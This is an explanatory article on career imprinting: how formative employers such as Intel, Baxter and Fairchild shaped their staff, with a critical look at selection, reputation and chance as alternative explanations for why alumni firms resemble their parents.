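# Career imprinting: how early employers shape their staff, and how alumni carry norms into new organizations

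## What a career imprint is

A career imprint is the set of skills, contacts, confidence and working assumptions that people take away from an employer, usually one they joined early in their careers. Management researchers use the idea to explain why people who worked for the same company often keep working in similar ways after they leave, and why some companies produce many leaders whose later organizations resemble one another. A company or training programme with this lasting effect is called a formative organization, and its former staff or members are its alumni.

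The investor John Doerr is a well-known example. He joined the chipmaker Intel in 1974 after working as a design engineer at Monsanto, according to a profile on the website Edge. At Intel he learned a way of setting goals, called objectives and key results (OKRs), from Andy Grove, later the company's chief executive. An objective is what a team wants to achieve, and key results are a few measurable signs that it is getting there. In the autumn of 1999 Doerr, by then a venture capitalist and an early investor in Google, spent 90 minutes explaining the method to about thirty people, nearly all of Google's staff at the time. Doerr (2018), in *How Does Google Get Things Done?*, called it "the practice that moulded me at Intel".

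Google's leaders tried the method for a couple of quarters and kept it. Google's *Set goals with OKRs* explains that the company sets goals every year and every quarter, shows them to all staff, and grades each key result from 0 to 1. An average of 0.6 to 0.7 counts as good, because a team that always scores 1 has aimed too low. Dick Costolo, who had worked at Google, later used the method as Twitter's chief executive. Doerr has written a book promoting OKRs, so his view of how much they helped Google calls for some caution. It is easier to establish that the method spread from Intel to Google to Twitter, each time through someone who had seen it used at the previous company.

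### The four parts

Monica Higgins, then a professor at Harvard Business School, developed the idea in her 2005 book *Career Imprints*, which drew on the careers of managers who went on to run biotechnology firms. In Bridgespan's *Career Imprinting* (2016), an interview about the book, she divided an imprint into capabilities, connections, confidence and cognition.

Capabilities are the skills people gain by working at a company. Procter & Gamble's product managers are known for being among the best trained, and other firms seek them out. Marlon Cousin, an executive recruiter, estimated in Black Enterprise's *Can't Shake It* that a recruit needs about five years to become what he called a "P&G'er", someone who is methodical, thorough and attentive to detail.

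Connections are the relationships that people form at an employer and keep. Higgins imagined ten people who had together planned a nonprofit's growth from $2 million to $15 million in five years. She suggested that an organization could staff a new initiative with such a team, whose members would already understand one another, but added that a group like this may think less broadly than a mixed one.

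Higgins uses "confidence" to mean the belief that one can learn and get things done in a particular way, which is narrower than self-assurance. Someone who has spent years in a company where projects cut across departments will usually feel able to work across departments elsewhere, but may feel much less capable in a firm where departments work separately.

Cognition covers assumptions about how work should be done. Grove held that what people know matters less than what they do with it. Nusca (2018) reported in *How John Doerr Keeps Companies On the Right Track* that Doerr was still paraphrasing this view at the TED conference in 2018, more than forty years after joining Intel. Assumptions are probably the hardest of the four to study, since people who hold them may take them for common sense. Most norms also fall into this category. A norm is a shared expectation, written or unwritten,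 about how work should be done or what is acceptable.

In practice, the parts of an imprint are mixed together. Dwayne Crawford, whose first job out of school was at IBM, took from it both skills and an idea of what an executive is like. He told Black Enterprise that he had watched how the senior sales representatives dressed, behaved and handled deals, and had modelled himself on them. He later managed people at a bank and a security company, and then ran the daily operations of a nonprofit, 100 Black Men of America, in much the same way.

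A career imprint differs from organizational culture because it belongs to the people who worked at an organization in a given period, while the culture can stay much the same for decades. By Google's account, Doerr arrived at Intel while the company was moving from memory chips to microprocessors, and Grove's team was using OKRs to hold everyone to a short list of priorities. An engineer who joined in a calmer decade could have encountered the same culture and left with a different imprint. An imprint is also broader than training, since an accounting course teaches a skill but need not change anyone's contacts or assumptions.

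An employer's reputation is harder to distinguish from a career imprint. A famous name on a résumé helps people get hired elsewhere even if they learned nothing in that job, so a record of alumni in senior posts isn't enough to separate the two effects. Founders also leave an imprint, but on the firm rather than on a person, because their early decisions about structure and hiring keep shaping it long afterwards. Both kinds of imprint can occur in one career, when a founder builds a new firm on habits learned at an old one.

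### Why early jobs, and which employers

Higgins stresses the early career because she considers young people impressionable. She compared new entrants to a blank slate and a sponge. According to Black Enterprise, the sensitive period runs from leaving education to the end of one's thirties. That is a long period, and the comparisons do not explain why it ends.

In *How does your early career imprint shape your future success?*, an interview with the Toronto business school where he teaches, Tilcsik gave a more specific account, placing the sensitive periods at transitions, such as the move from education into work or a switch to a very different kind of job. At those times, people's routines loosen and they look to those around them for cues. After a while they settle into habits and learn more slowly. The two accounts agree about a first job but differ on a 45-year-old who changes profession.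 The change could leave a deep mark if transitions are what matter, but should leave little if youth is. Higgins allowed for something like the deeper effect when she suggested that people who move from business into nonprofit work might form an imprint from that shared experience.

Higgins expected a strong imprint where an organization hires many people at about the same time, gives them similar jobs and has a strong culture. The reasoning is that recruits who face the same tasks together learn the same lessons and confirm them for one another. Demanding work should strengthen the effect. Bridgespan's introduction to the interview mentions boot-camp-style orientations, which people remember for years along with the colleagues who went through them too, and periods of rapid growth that create lasting alliances.

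These conditions are plausible but difficult to test. A company that hires large groups of young people for the same hard job, and prides itself on its culture, is also likely to choose recruits who already resemble one another. The conditions that should produce a strong imprint would therefore also produce similarities among alumni that look like an imprint but come from hiring.

A strong imprint is not always useful. Tilcsik studied people in professional services, whose work depends heavily on how the firm and the economy are doing. He found that joining in ordinary times was best for later performance, and that recruits who arrived in a boom or a slump could learn lessons that no longer fit once conditions returned to normal. Someone who starts in a slump, for instance, may learn to avoid risk and keep avoiding it even when the firm needs some. Cousin thought that most people who fail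 after changing employers are competent enough, but expect what worked at their previous company to work again and do not take on the new firm's imprint. Tilcsik also said he did not yet know whether people carried the imprints he had found into other organizations. A habit that lasts for years inside one firm may still depend on that firm's surroundings, so it may not survive a change of employer.

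### Three claims in one story

The popular story of a formative organization combines three claims: the employer changes the person, the person reaches a position of influence, and the person then rebuilds the old employer's norms somewhere new. All three seem to hold in Doerr's case, but they need not hold in every case. An attempt by General Motors to learn from Toyota shows where the process can fail.

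In 1984 Toyota and GM opened a joint plant in California, New United Motor Manufacturing Inc., or NUMMI. This American Life's *NUMMI 2015* (2015) recounts how Toyota showed GM there how it built better cars at lower cost. GM's original group of sixteen managers at the plant became known as the NUMMI commandos. One of them, Steve Bera, stayed two years. According to Lean Blog's *Steve Bera, Reflections on NUMMI and #Lean, Part 2* (2016), he feared getting lost back in the regular GM, and he spent the next thirty years teaching Toyota's methods in various industries. The plant had evidently changed him, but those who went back to GM first did not gain influence there. Inkpen's *Knowledge Transfer and International Joint Ventures* (2008) described the first returning advisers as isolated "itinerants" who shared no common language with their colleagues.

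Other commandos did get a plant to work on, in Van Nuys, California, but failed there too. Lean Blog's *Lessons from NUMMI's Closing* (2010) quotes one of them, Larry Spiegel: "The lack of receptiveness to change was so deep." Inkpen attributes GM's early failures to what it tried to copy. GM installed some of Toyota's tools in its own plants, including the andon cord, which a worker pulls to signal a problem on the line. But these tools work only where workers already operate in teams that can respond, which GM's plants lacked.

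The failure was not permanent. Inkpen (2005), in *Learning through alliances*, concluded that knowledge passed from Toyota through NUMMI was a key factor in GM's later gains in quality and productivity. This American Life was less positive, and said that GM's cars still fell short of Japanese imports. Inkpen (2008) credited the eventual transfer mostly to systematic arrangements for sharing knowledge. Lou Farinola's career is one sign of the change. According to the Lean Enterprise Institute, he was at GM's Cadillac division in 1986 when people returning from NUMMI first tried to install Toyota's system, and he led a manufacturing system for all of GM from 2002 to 2007. The commandos also had to overcome the settled habits of a huge company. A founder with ten new employees does not, which is one reason to expect that rebuilding a norm is easier in a new firm than in an old one.

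### Other reasons why organizations look alike

The most serious alternative explanation to imprinting is selection, in which alumni differ from other people because of who joined, not because of how the work changed them. Both employers and applicants contribute to selection, since each chooses the other. If a consulting firm hires people who already like structured argument, its alumni will like structured argument even if the firm taught them nothing.

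Selection can also happen at the next employer. Higgins advised organizations that need change to look for candidates with a suitable imprint. An organization that follows this advice has decided what it wants before the new leader arrives, and might have moved in that direction under a different leader.

Researchers remove the problem when they can assign people at random. Eesley and Wang, in *Social Influence in Career Choice*, studied an entrepreneurship class that randomly assigned students either an entrepreneur or a non-entrepreneur as a mentor. Students mentored by entrepreneurs were more likely to take up entrepreneurial careers, and the effect was strongest among those whose parents were not entrepreneurs. This is good evidence that contact with a particular person can alter a career, though a class mentor has much less influence than an employer.

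Employers rarely hire at random. *Social Influence Given (Partially) Deliberate Matching* (Liu, Stuart and Azoulay, 2017) proposes a way to study influence without random assignment. People choose their associates for a few reasons that matter to the relationship, and are then exposed to traits they never considered. Suppose that a young scientist picks a laboratory for its research topic, and its head turns out to start companies. If the scientist later works on the same topic, that is weak evidence of influence, because the topic was the reason for the choice. A later interest in starting companies is stronger evidence. The method depends on knowing what people considered when they chose, which is often hard to establish.

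Organizations can resemble each other for other reasons, most obviously because outsiders copy a method. The retailer Sears introduced OKRs to 20,000 employees. It did not need Intel or Google alumni to do this, because the method is described in books and talks, and Google's investment arm has presented it to many start-ups. *The OKR Origin Story*, published on Doerr's own website, What Matters, traces Grove's OKRs partly to the management writer Peter Drucker, who introduced "management by objectives" in the 1950s. It also traces them to Grove's dissatisfaction with his previous employer, where he had seen expertise valued above execution. So a former employer can also shape a new organization by giving its leader something to reject, and a researcher who looks only for resemblance will miss this influence.

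Shared outside pressure is another possible explanation for similarities between firms. Firms that start in the same period face similar investors, customers, laws and technology. Tilcsik notes that research going back to the 1960s has found traces of a firm's founding era in its structure decades later. Two companies of the same age may therefore seem related only because they developed under the same conditions.

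Some resemblance between firms is due to chance. If half of all firms in an industry hold a weekly meeting of the whole staff, a new firm will match an unrelated older one on that habit half the time. Across ten equally common habits that are independent of each other, the two firms will match on five on average, and the probability that they match on none is (1/2)¹⁰, or about one in a thousand. Anyone who looks for a likeness after the fact will therefore almost certainly find one. A better test is whether a parent organization's offspring, meaning the later organizations that its former staff founded, resemble the parent more than they resemble other firms of the same age and trade.

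The three claims therefore call for different evidence. Testing whether an employer changes people requires studies with some protection against selection. Natural experiments offer it because circumstances, rather than a researcher, sort people into different conditions nearly at random. Admissions cutoffs also offer it because applicants just above the line should be like those just below it in everything except admission. Researchers call a comparison of these two groups a regression discontinuity. Studies of people who change workplaces help show how long the change lasts. Company family trees, which record who founded which firm after working where, help show whether alumni reach positions of influence, although a tree of successful firms leaves out the alumni who did not succeed. The main evidence on whether alumni rebuild norms comes from comparing parent firms with their offspring.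 Case histories like Doerr's can follow one person through all three steps and suggest how each works, but they don't show how often the whole sequence happens.

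## The Baxter study: managers who went on to run biotechnology firms

In the 1970s and early 1980s, scientists and investors founded the first companies to make medicines by genetic engineering. These biotechnology firms needed business managers, and a surprising number of those they hired came from Baxter, a hospital-supply company based near Chicago. Baxter sold intravenous solutions, blood bags and artificial kidneys, and did no genetic engineering. Large drug makers such as Merck seem more likely to have trained the managers of a new drug industry. Monica Higgins wrote *Career Imprints* to explain why Baxter produced so many of the industry's leaders.

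Her main data were the career histories of about 3,200 executives and directors of biotechnology firms that went public between 1979 and 1996. She also interviewed Baxter alumni, whom she called the "Baxter Boys". BioCentury's *Henri* (2017) reports the central count, that more than one in five of these biotechnology firms had a Baxter alumnus on the team that took them public. The best-known alumni include Henri Termeer of Genzyme, Gabriel Schmergel of Genetics Institute, Robert Carpenter of Integrated Genetics and Ted Greene of Hybritech.

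One in five is the share of firms with a Baxter alumnus on the team, and the share of executives and directors who came from Baxter may be much smaller. Suppose that each team had ten executives and directors, and that Baxter alumni were spread across teams at random. If a fraction p of all these people came from Baxter, the chance that a team has at least one of them is 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰, which reaches one in five when p is about 2.2%. That would still be a lot for a single employer, but whether it is disproportionate depends on how many managers Baxter had. Suppose one company has 200 young managers, 20 of whom go on to lead biotechnology firms, and another has 2,000, 40 of whom do. The second company would appear twice as often in the career histories, although its managers were only a fifth as likely to make the move. Higgins later counted where leaders in education used to work too, and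 comparing employers this way also requires knowing how many people worked at each one.

Higgins's explanation has three headings: place, people and paths.

### Place

Higgins's *Career Imprints* traces an employer's imprint to its systems, structure, strategy and culture. Baxter's strategy was growth. Schmergel put the company's sales at $70 million when he joined in 1967 (*Gabriel Schmergel*, an oral history from 2011 and 2012), and Termeer remembered revenues of about $270 million in 1973 (*Henri Termeer*, an oral history begun in 2006). A company that nearly quadruples in six years creates senior posts faster than it can train people for them, which probably made Baxter's chief executive, William Graham, more willing to appoint young people to them.

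Baxter's structure gave those young managers most of a business to run. The company divided its foreign operations by country, and its German subsidiary handled its own sales, distribution, clinical trials and dealings with regulators. The subsidiary had no factory and did very little research, but its head's job was otherwise fairly close to that of a small company's chief executive. Schmergel recalled that Baxter expected total commitment and paid only fairly well, but managers were "rewarded with enormous responsibilities".

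Baxter also changed at a good time for the biotechnology industry. Vernon Loucks succeeded Graham as chief executive, and by Termeer's account the company turned towards medical devices and away from science. A consulting firm told Baxter that it was already too late to enter biotechnology. Termeer ran research at a Baxter division in California and wanted to develop the new methods there, but Baxter did not let him. Colleagues he respected were leaving to start or take over biotechnology firms, and venture capitalists were calling Baxter executives with offers.

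The number of Baxter alumni in biotechnology therefore reflects how many managers had reason to leave, as well as what they had learned. Outside events helped too. *Translating Emergent Technologies into Novel Therapeutics* (Umemura, 2025), a history of the industry around Boston, gives much of the credit to universities, hospitals, investors and timing. In 1980 the US Supreme Court confirmed that inventors could patent genetically modified organisms, and in 1983 Congress gave companies temporary protection from competition for drugs that treat rare diseases. The people Graham had hired around 1970 had about ten years of management experience just as these changes were drawing money into new firms that lacked managers.

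### People

Graham recruited MBA graduates from a handful of leading American business schools when few companies did. He went to Harvard himself to interview candidates. Schmergel had graduated in the top 5% of his Harvard class and had five or six job offers. Termeer came from the University of Virginia, where Baxter was looking for people who spoke European languages and could become general managers in Europe.

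Termeer and Schmergel had both led others before Baxter hired them, so neither was the blank slate to which Higgins compared people at the start of their careers. At 19 or 20, Termeer was an officer in the Dutch air force, in charge of stores and supplies at an airbase and giving orders to 50-year-old sergeants. He called those years formative for his self-confidence and traced his wish to run something to them. He then spent more than two years computerizing a British shoe company. Schmergel fled Hungary at 16, after the failed 1956 uprising, and at 23 commanded a US Army platoon in Germany that included Korean War veterans. Both men arrived at Baxter with plenty of confidence, which is one of Higgins's four parts of an imprint.

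The same difficulty arises with the way Schmergel managed people. Graham's programme worked on what Schmergel called a "sink or swim" philosophy, and Schmergel ran his own organizations that way, giving people very hard tasks and telling them to come back when they had finished. He traced the habit to his life as an immigrant, when he worked in a supermarket every day after school while learning English, but a researcher who compared Baxter with Genetics Institute could easily conclude that he had brought it from Baxter. Baxter may have strengthened the habit or simply suited someone who already had it.

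Baxter also sorted its recruits after hiring them. They began as assistants to senior executives, who gave them projects and watched how they coped. After a year or two, the company either gave them substantial jobs or encouraged them to look elsewhere. By Schmergel's account, Baxter then had no women or African Americans among its senior executives. The managers who later moved into biotechnology had thus passed through two rounds of selection and were probably rather alike to begin with.

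### Paths

The two oral histories agree closely about what happened to the recruits next. In 1969, when Schmergel was 29 and had been at Baxter for two years, his boss asked him to take over the struggling German business at once. The boss left for Japan, and Schmergel flew to Munich with a letter authorizing him to dismiss the general manager, a war veteran about twice his age. The next day the sales manager missed a meeting of the whole sales force, and Schmergel dismissed him as well. Two years later Baxter sent him to run a Belgian factory with 500 workers, although he had never managed a factory and spoke no French.

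By 1976 Schmergel was in charge of Europe and needed a new manager for Germany. According to Xconomy's *Bio Leaders Mourn Passing of Genzyme Exec, Orphan Drug Innovator Termeer*, he had noticed Termeer early and recruited him for the post. Termeer, then also 29, recalled getting the call on a Monday and flying out that night. At Munich airport he hid behind a pillar from the outgoing manager, who was about to resign over dinner. He took over at seven the next morning, and by ten all the staff below management were on strike. Schmergel stayed for a few hours, then left without a word because he wanted Termeer to be independent.

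Schmergel was treating a newcomer much as his own boss had treated him, which is what imprinting would predict. He also copied the recruitment programme. Soon after taking charge of Europe in 1975, he went to INSEAD, a business school in France, and hired a graduate as his assistant, reasoning that if Graham had an MBA programme, he should too. This is good evidence that a norm passed from one manager to another, but it happened inside Baxter, where the company's structure and Schmergel's superiors supported it.

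The evidence is more mixed once the two men ran their own companies. Schmergel left in 1981 to run Genetics Institute, which opened its first laboratory that June with five staff. He had never managed research, and learned the science from books and weekend meetings at a founder's kitchen table. Termeer became president of Genzyme in 1983, when it had seventeen employees. He hired manufacturing and regulatory staff early, on two continents, and sold enzymes for diagnostic tests to bring in money while the company worked on medicines. His early attention to sales and regulators resembles his work in Germany. The German subsidiary had no factory, but he had later taken on manufacturing at Baxter's division in California.

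They chose opposite ways to fund research, though. Schmergel raised money from established companies in return for a share in future products. His first partners were the Swiss drug maker Sandoz and Baxter itself, which put in $10 million. Termeer avoided research contracts with large corporations because he wanted Genzyme to own its technology. Both policies worked for a long time. Two men with nearly the same career at Baxter disagreed about something this basic to a young firm, so the imprint left them considerable room to choose. An account of the imprint should therefore specify in advance which habits alumni ought to share.

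Termeer kept changing after he left Baxter. In 1984 he watched a three-year-old boy with Gaucher disease, a rare inherited disorder, recover on an enzyme that Genzyme had supplied. He was 38 at the time and new to the industry. BioCentury describes this as the event that turned his ambition from business success to making medicines. In 1985 a panel of scientific advisers told him to drop the treatment because it had failed in the next patients, but he continued, and regulators approved it in 1991. The episode fits Tilcsik's view that people are open to influence at career transitions better than it fits the idea that youth is what matters.

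People who met at Baxter kept doing business together. While Termeer was still there, his division signed a contract with Schmergel's new company to develop blood proteins. BioCentury's *Baxter's busy alumni network* (1996) describes Boston Medical Investors, a group led by Carpenter whose members included Termeer, Schmergel and another Baxter alumnus, Stanley Erck. The group was financing a vaccine company more than twelve years after Termeer left Baxter. Genzyme later produced leaders too, and in KSL's *How Genzyme became a big source of biotech executives*, former colleagues credit Termeer's talent for spotting and developing people. That talent may owe something to Graham's example, although a fast-growing firm in a young industry would have produced some executives anyway.

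### Merck, Johnson & Johnson and Abbott

Higgins compared Baxter with three other health-care companies, Merck, Johnson & Johnson and Abbott. She called Baxter's imprint entrepreneurial and argued that each of the others left a different one. She told Bridgespan that an employer's imprint can be identified from the kinds of work experience its people have, so companies in the same industry can leave different imprints. For biotechnology, the important difference is between learning one function well and having to manage several at once. Someone who spends ten years rising through the marketing department of a large drug maker may become excellent at marketing while other departments handle distribution, clinical trials and regulators. Baxter's manager in Germany, at about thirty, had to deal with all of these, and Termeer also faced a strike there.

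Higgins's comparison of Baxter with Merck, Johnson & Johnson and Abbott is stronger evidence than the Baxter story alone. Managers at all four companies shared the advantages of working in health care at the time, such as knowledge of hospitals and the sudden demand for biotechnology executives, so these advantages cannot explain why Baxter stood out. General ability is also a less convincing explanation, since the other three companies could hire good graduates too.

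But the four companies differed in more than how they treated young managers. Baxter's Hyland division paid people for blood plasma and extracted proteins from it, including Factor VIII, which people with haemophilia need for their blood to clot. Biotechnology firms hoped to make the same proteins by genetic engineering, and they came to Baxter for money and customers. Termeer visited most of the well-known firms while at Hyland. Managers at a company without a plasma business would have had fewer such meetings, whatever their early training. The change of chief executive, which gave ambitious people a reason to leave, was also particular to Baxter.

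Higgins studied Baxter because it had an unusual number of alumni in biotechnology, which also creates a statistical problem. In any industry, some employer must have the most alumni, partly by luck, and with only four companies it is easy to find a feature that distinguishes that employer from the rest. A stronger test would classify many employers by how early they gave people general responsibility, without knowing what their alumni did next, and then count each employer's alumni in biotechnology.

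### The value of the employer's name

Another of Higgins's studies suggests a different reason why alumni of large health-care companies did well. When a firm goes public, an investment bank called the underwriter sells its shares. Outsiders find it hard to judge a young biotechnology firm, which may have no product for years, so the backing of a prestigious bank reassures them. In *Getting off to a good start*, Higgins and Gulati (2003) used five years of career history for each of the roughly 3,200 executives and directors to examine which firms obtain that backing.

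Higgins and Gulati sorted the executives' previous employers by where they stood relative to a biotechnology firm. Drug and health-care companies, which bring medicines to patients, were "downstream", and other biotechnology companies were "horizontal". Firms whose leaders had worked for prominent employers of either type were more likely to attract a prestigious bank. Firms whose leaders had a wider range of backgrounds, including "upstream" ones, also tended to have more prestigious banks, though how strongly depended on how uncertain the technology was. Higgins and Gulati interpreted executives' experience as a symbol of legitimacy. On this reading, a bank may value a former Baxter manager for the name on his résumé, whether or not Baxter changed how he worked.

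Investors cared about managers' backgrounds long before a firm went public. The backers of Genetics Institute had promised $6 million but kept it in escrow until a business person joined. At Genzyme, the venture capitalists wanted a chief executive with a record in health care, and pressed the existing one, whose career had been in packaging, to accept Termeer. If a Baxter career made it easier to get hired, raise money and attract an investment bank, then more firms with Baxter alumni would have gone public. Higgins's sample contains firms that went public, so it would include many Baxter alumni even if they managed no better than anyone else.

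The comparison with other companies is some evidence against this reading. Merck and Johnson & Johnson were at least as famous as Baxter, so if only prestige mattered, their alumni should have been in equal demand. But a reputation can be specific to a type of job. According to Termeer, venture capitalists were looking to mature companies, and to Baxter in particular. Schmergel's move in 1981 may have encouraged investors to try other Baxter managers, and those appointments would have drawn attention to still more. In that case, a small early lead could have grown large without any difference in training.

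Higgins (2007), in *Where Do Alliances Come From?*, used the same career histories to study partnerships between young biotechnology firms and established companies. Partners tended to match in status and in role, which again suggests that career backgrounds helped firms form partnerships. Baxter's investment in Genetics Institute came about more personally. When Schmergel left Baxter, he told the company that he could be its way into biotechnology and reminded his colleagues that they knew him. About six months later, he came back to ask for money. Higgins counts connections as part of an imprint, so her theory can include this case, but the connections do not show that Baxter changed how he thought or worked.

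### Interviews with people who succeeded

Interviews are good evidence of what young managers did at Baxter, but weaker evidence of what caused their later success. Termeer and Schmergel separately gave matching accounts of the assistant posts, the sudden transfers and the bosses who left them alone. But successful people tend to trace their success to their early jobs, and they may also have learned the theory of career imprinting. When Termeer described his career in May 2006, he knew that he featured in Higgins's book, and he summarized its argument for his interviewer. Carpenter wrote in an endorsement for the book that Baxter had "the most profound influence on my life and career". He can say how important it felt, but he can't know what he would have become at another company.

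Information about the people missing from the study would help to answer that. Some of Graham's recruits failed as assistants, and others stayed at Baxter or left for ordinary corporate jobs. If most of them had the same early responsibility but never led a new firm, that responsibility was not enough to produce founders and chief executives. Career histories traced back from biotechnology leaders cannot show how many such people there were.

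It would also help to know what recruits were like before Baxter hired them. Schmergel's Harvard classmates provide a rough comparison. When he returned to the United States in 1979, he met some who had built and sold companies, including a few who had retired at forty. They had become entrepreneurs without Baxter, and a friend from this network introduced him to the investors behind Genetics Institute. Baxter had competed with Dow Chemical, W. R. Grace and others to hire Schmergel. A study of graduates who turned down Baxter for another employer would come closer to showing what its recruits might have done without it, although those who accepted may already have been more adventurous.

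## Family trees of companies: Fairchild and PayPal

Higgins began with an industry and looked back at where its leaders had worked. A company family tree starts with one employer and adds the firms its former staff founded, then the firms that came out of those. Researchers say that an organization "spawns" the founders and leaders it produces. The two best-known trees belong to Fairchild Semiconductor, an early maker of silicon chips, and PayPal, an online payments company. Both include many successful firms, but how much they show about an employer's influence depends on what the person drawing the tree counts as a link.

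### What counts as descent

Under the strictest rule, a new firm descends from an old one only if a founder came directly from it. The chipmaker Advanced Micro Devices (AMD) meets this rule, since the Computer History Museum's *Fairchildren*, an online guide to companies that grew out of Fairchild, lists eight AMD founders, all from Fairchild.

Counting Apple as a descendant of Fairchild requires a looser rule. Two of its founders came from Atari and the third from Hewlett-Packard, but Mike Markkula, who had worked at Fairchild and Intel, became its chairman and helped raise its early funding. Counting Oracle requires an even looser rule. None of its founders came from Fairchild either, but the museum includes it because Sequoia Capital, a venture capital firm founded by a Fairchild alumnus, invested in it, and because it bought Sun Microsystems in 2009. Sun's founders came from Stanford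 and Berkeley.

These links give an old employer's norms very different chances of reaching the new firm. A founder decides how the firm hires and manages from the first day, and a chairman has some say in it. An investor usually has much less. One exception was John Doerr, an investor in Google who taught its staff the goal-setting method he had learned at Intel. The evidence for this is his talk to the staff, and his investment alone would not have shown that any habit had passed between the companies.

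The number of generations between two firms also matters. If each new firm kept half of what made its parent distinctive, a firm four steps down the tree would keep (1/2)⁴, or about 6%, of what made the first one distinctive. The half is an invented figure, and some norms probably last much better than others, but a long line of descent is weak evidence of resemblance unless each firm keeps a very large share of what made its parent distinctive.

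Whoever draws the tree must also choose where it starts. All eight founders of Fairchild came from William Shockley's transistor company, so every descendant of Fairchild also descends from Shockley's company. The journalist Don Hoefler (1971), in *Silicon Valley U.S.A.*, the articles that popularized the name "Silicon Valley", called Shockley's firm the direct antecedent of nearly every semiconductor company in the area. Shockley had come from Bell Labs, so the tree could equally start there. A company can also move from one tree to another. People from Sperry founded National Semiconductor in Connecticut in 1959, and it joined Fairchild's tree only in 1967, when new investors brought in managers from Fairchild and moved its headquarters to California.

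### From Shockley to Intel

Shockley shared a Nobel Prize for inventing the transistor, a device that switches and amplifies electric signals. In 1956 he opened his laboratory in Mountain View, California. His former colleagues at Bell Labs would not move there, so he hired young scientists from around the country. One of them, the chemist Gordon Moore, was employee number 18. In *The Accidental Entrepreneur*, a 1994 memoir, Moore wrote that Shockley had superb intuition for physics and odd ideas about motivating people. Shockley once told a group of PhDs to run a production line to find out whether they suited the business. After a minor problem at the company, he decided that the entire staff should take lie-detector tests.

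Moore and several colleagues asked Shockley's backer, Arnold Beckman, to move him into an advisory role. When that failed, eight of them left in 1957. One of them wrote to a New York investment bank to ask whether some employer might hire the whole group, and the bankers told them to start their own company instead. Moore recalled that the idea appealed partly because they had all bought houses and would not have to move. More than thirty companies turned the bankers down before Fairchild Camera and Instrument, a New York company, put up about $1.4 million for an option to buy the new business.

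Fairchild Semiconductor grew very fast. *How Did Silicon Valley Become Silicon Valley*, a 2014 report by Morris and Penido for the entrepreneurship organization Endeavor, puts its sales at $21 million in 1960 and $90 million by the mid-1960s. Jean Hoerni, one of the eight, devised the planar process, which made transistors more reliable and much easier to mass-produce. Robert Noyce, another of the eight, used it to put a whole circuit on one chip.

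People began leaving Fairchild almost at once. The eight founders had hired a general manager, Ed Baldwin, because none of them knew how to run a company. In 1959 he left with ten people to start Rheem Semiconductor. Four of the founders left in 1961 to form Amelco, and another group started Signetics. Charles Sporck, a later general manager, led the team that rebuilt National Semiconductor. Noyce and Moore founded Intel in 1968, after Noyce saw that the parent company would not make him its chief executive, and other alumni founded AMD in 1969. In 1972 Eugene Kleiner, one of the eight, co-founded the venture capital firm Kleiner Perkins, and fellow alumnus Don Valentine founded another, Sequoia.

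### What they carried and what they rejected

Technology is the easiest thing to trace from Fairchild to its offspring. Baldwin's group left with the company's process manual, a thick book of manufacturing recipes, and one of the Rheem people later confirmed this to Hoefler. Rheem settled the resulting lawsuit by paying $70,000 and giving up one of Fairchild's process steps. Moore recalled that every new idea at Fairchild led to at least one new company, because the firm could not pursue them all. Intel's first big success used silicon-gate transistors, and *Fairchild Semiconductor* (Laws, 2017) credits Fairchild engineers with building the first commercial devices of that type. But technology could also spread without alumni, as it did when all the major manufacturers licensed the planar process.

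Sources disagree about Fairchild's stock options, which let staff buy shares at a fixed price. An exhibit text from the Computer History Museum says that Fairchild granted them early and that this encouraged people to take risks. Hoefler, writing when many of the people involved were still in the industry, called the company's plan for key employees "penurious". Laws found that later employees received little or no stock. Nuttall reported in a 2007 Financial Times article, *Silicon Valley's founding fathers*, that options came late and that the parent company's high share price made them worthless. Murray Siegel, the first person the eight hired, told Nuttall that staff were better off joining a start-up, where they could get options at a dollar or less.

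Hoefler's and Siegel's accounts, which are more specific than the exhibit text, suggest that Fairchild's staff wanted generous options and did not get them. Competition for engineers then helped to spread such options. When James McMullen and his colleagues were raising money for the firm that became Electronic Arrays, the company they approached would give shares to the founders but not options to other key staff. The founders needed the options for recruiting, so the deal collapsed and they found other backers. By the late 1960s a local chip company would probably have had to offer options even if its founders had never worked at Fairchild.

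Fairchild's informality has a less certain origin. Laws contrasts it with the "almost feudal" management style of Fairchild's East Coast parent, and argues that employees took it to Intel, AMD and National, from which it spread to later companies. He worked at both Fairchild and AMD, so he knew the style first-hand but was not a detached observer. Another history by the Computer History Museum traces Fairchild's openness back to Hewlett-Packard, whose managers walked around and talked to staff directly. Yet Morris and Penido report that only one early chip company in the area had a co-founder from Hewlett-Packard or the local microwave firms. If Fairchild's managers did learn from Hewlett-Packard, they probably learned as neighbours. A family tree doesn't show that kind of influence, and later firms could have picked up Fairchild's style in the same way.

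Readiness to leave is perhaps the norm that Fairchild spread most clearly. Moore called it the "if-that-jerk-can-do-it-so-can-I syndrome". Sporck remembered seeing colleagues start successful companies, then looking in the mirror and asking himself what he was going to do. Both men describe people following an example, which requires no training and can influence people at other companies. Hoefler thought that the founders' success had encouraged new firms more than anything else, although people exaggerated how rich the founders had become. Noyce's total capital gain from Fairchild was $240,000, while the founders of General Micro-Electronics, a Fairchild offshoot that failed, made $300,000 each.

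Even this norm depended on the next employer. Former Fairchild employees had started Signetics, but by 1971 it had produced remarkably few new companies. When two of its most valued employees wanted to start their own company, its head persuaded them to create a subsidiary under Signetics's owner, Corning Glass Works. Fairchild's parent company had used much of the semiconductor division's profit to pay for acquisitions and had tried to impose East Coast working conditions in California. The contrast suggests that an owner's policies strongly influenced how many people left.

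Intel was shaped partly by Fairchild's mistakes, which Moore wrote that he and Noyce had decided not to repeat. For example, Fairchild recorded a sale as soon as a chip reached a distributor, a firm that bought chips and resold them. When Motorola introduced a cheaper competing product, Fairchild thought it could not afford to match the price, because it would have had to reverse sales it had already counted. Fairchild's faults also helped inspire the OKRs that Andy Grove developed after he followed Noyce and Moore from Fairchild to Intel.

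The size of the technological opportunity may also explain the family's success. *Learning the Silicon Valley Way* (Davis, 2001) revisits Moore's time at Shockley's company, Fairchild and Intel, and stresses both this opportunity and what managers learned by running scientific businesses. A new technology with this many uses would have supported many new firms whoever founded them, even without an imprint. Selection also played a part. The banker Arthur Rock said he expected the eight founders to be good because Shockley had chosen them. Shockley may have contributed more to Fairchild by picking its founders than by anything he taught them.

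### Why the counts differ

Published counts of Fairchild's offspring, or "Fairchildren", range from 15 to more than 2,000. Hoefler began the genealogy in 1968. *Fairchild / Silicon Valley genealogy chart* (Hoefler, Smallwood and Vincler, 1977) was the first published version of a chart that the semiconductor trade association SEMI later updated.

| Date | Count | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
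| 1968 | 15 | Local semiconductor companies | Hoefler's article, cited by Laws |
| 1971 | 23 | Bay Area semiconductor companies, starting with those who left Shockley | Hoefler |
| 1977 | 66 | Semiconductor companies founded from 1959 to 1976 | Hoefler and colleagues |
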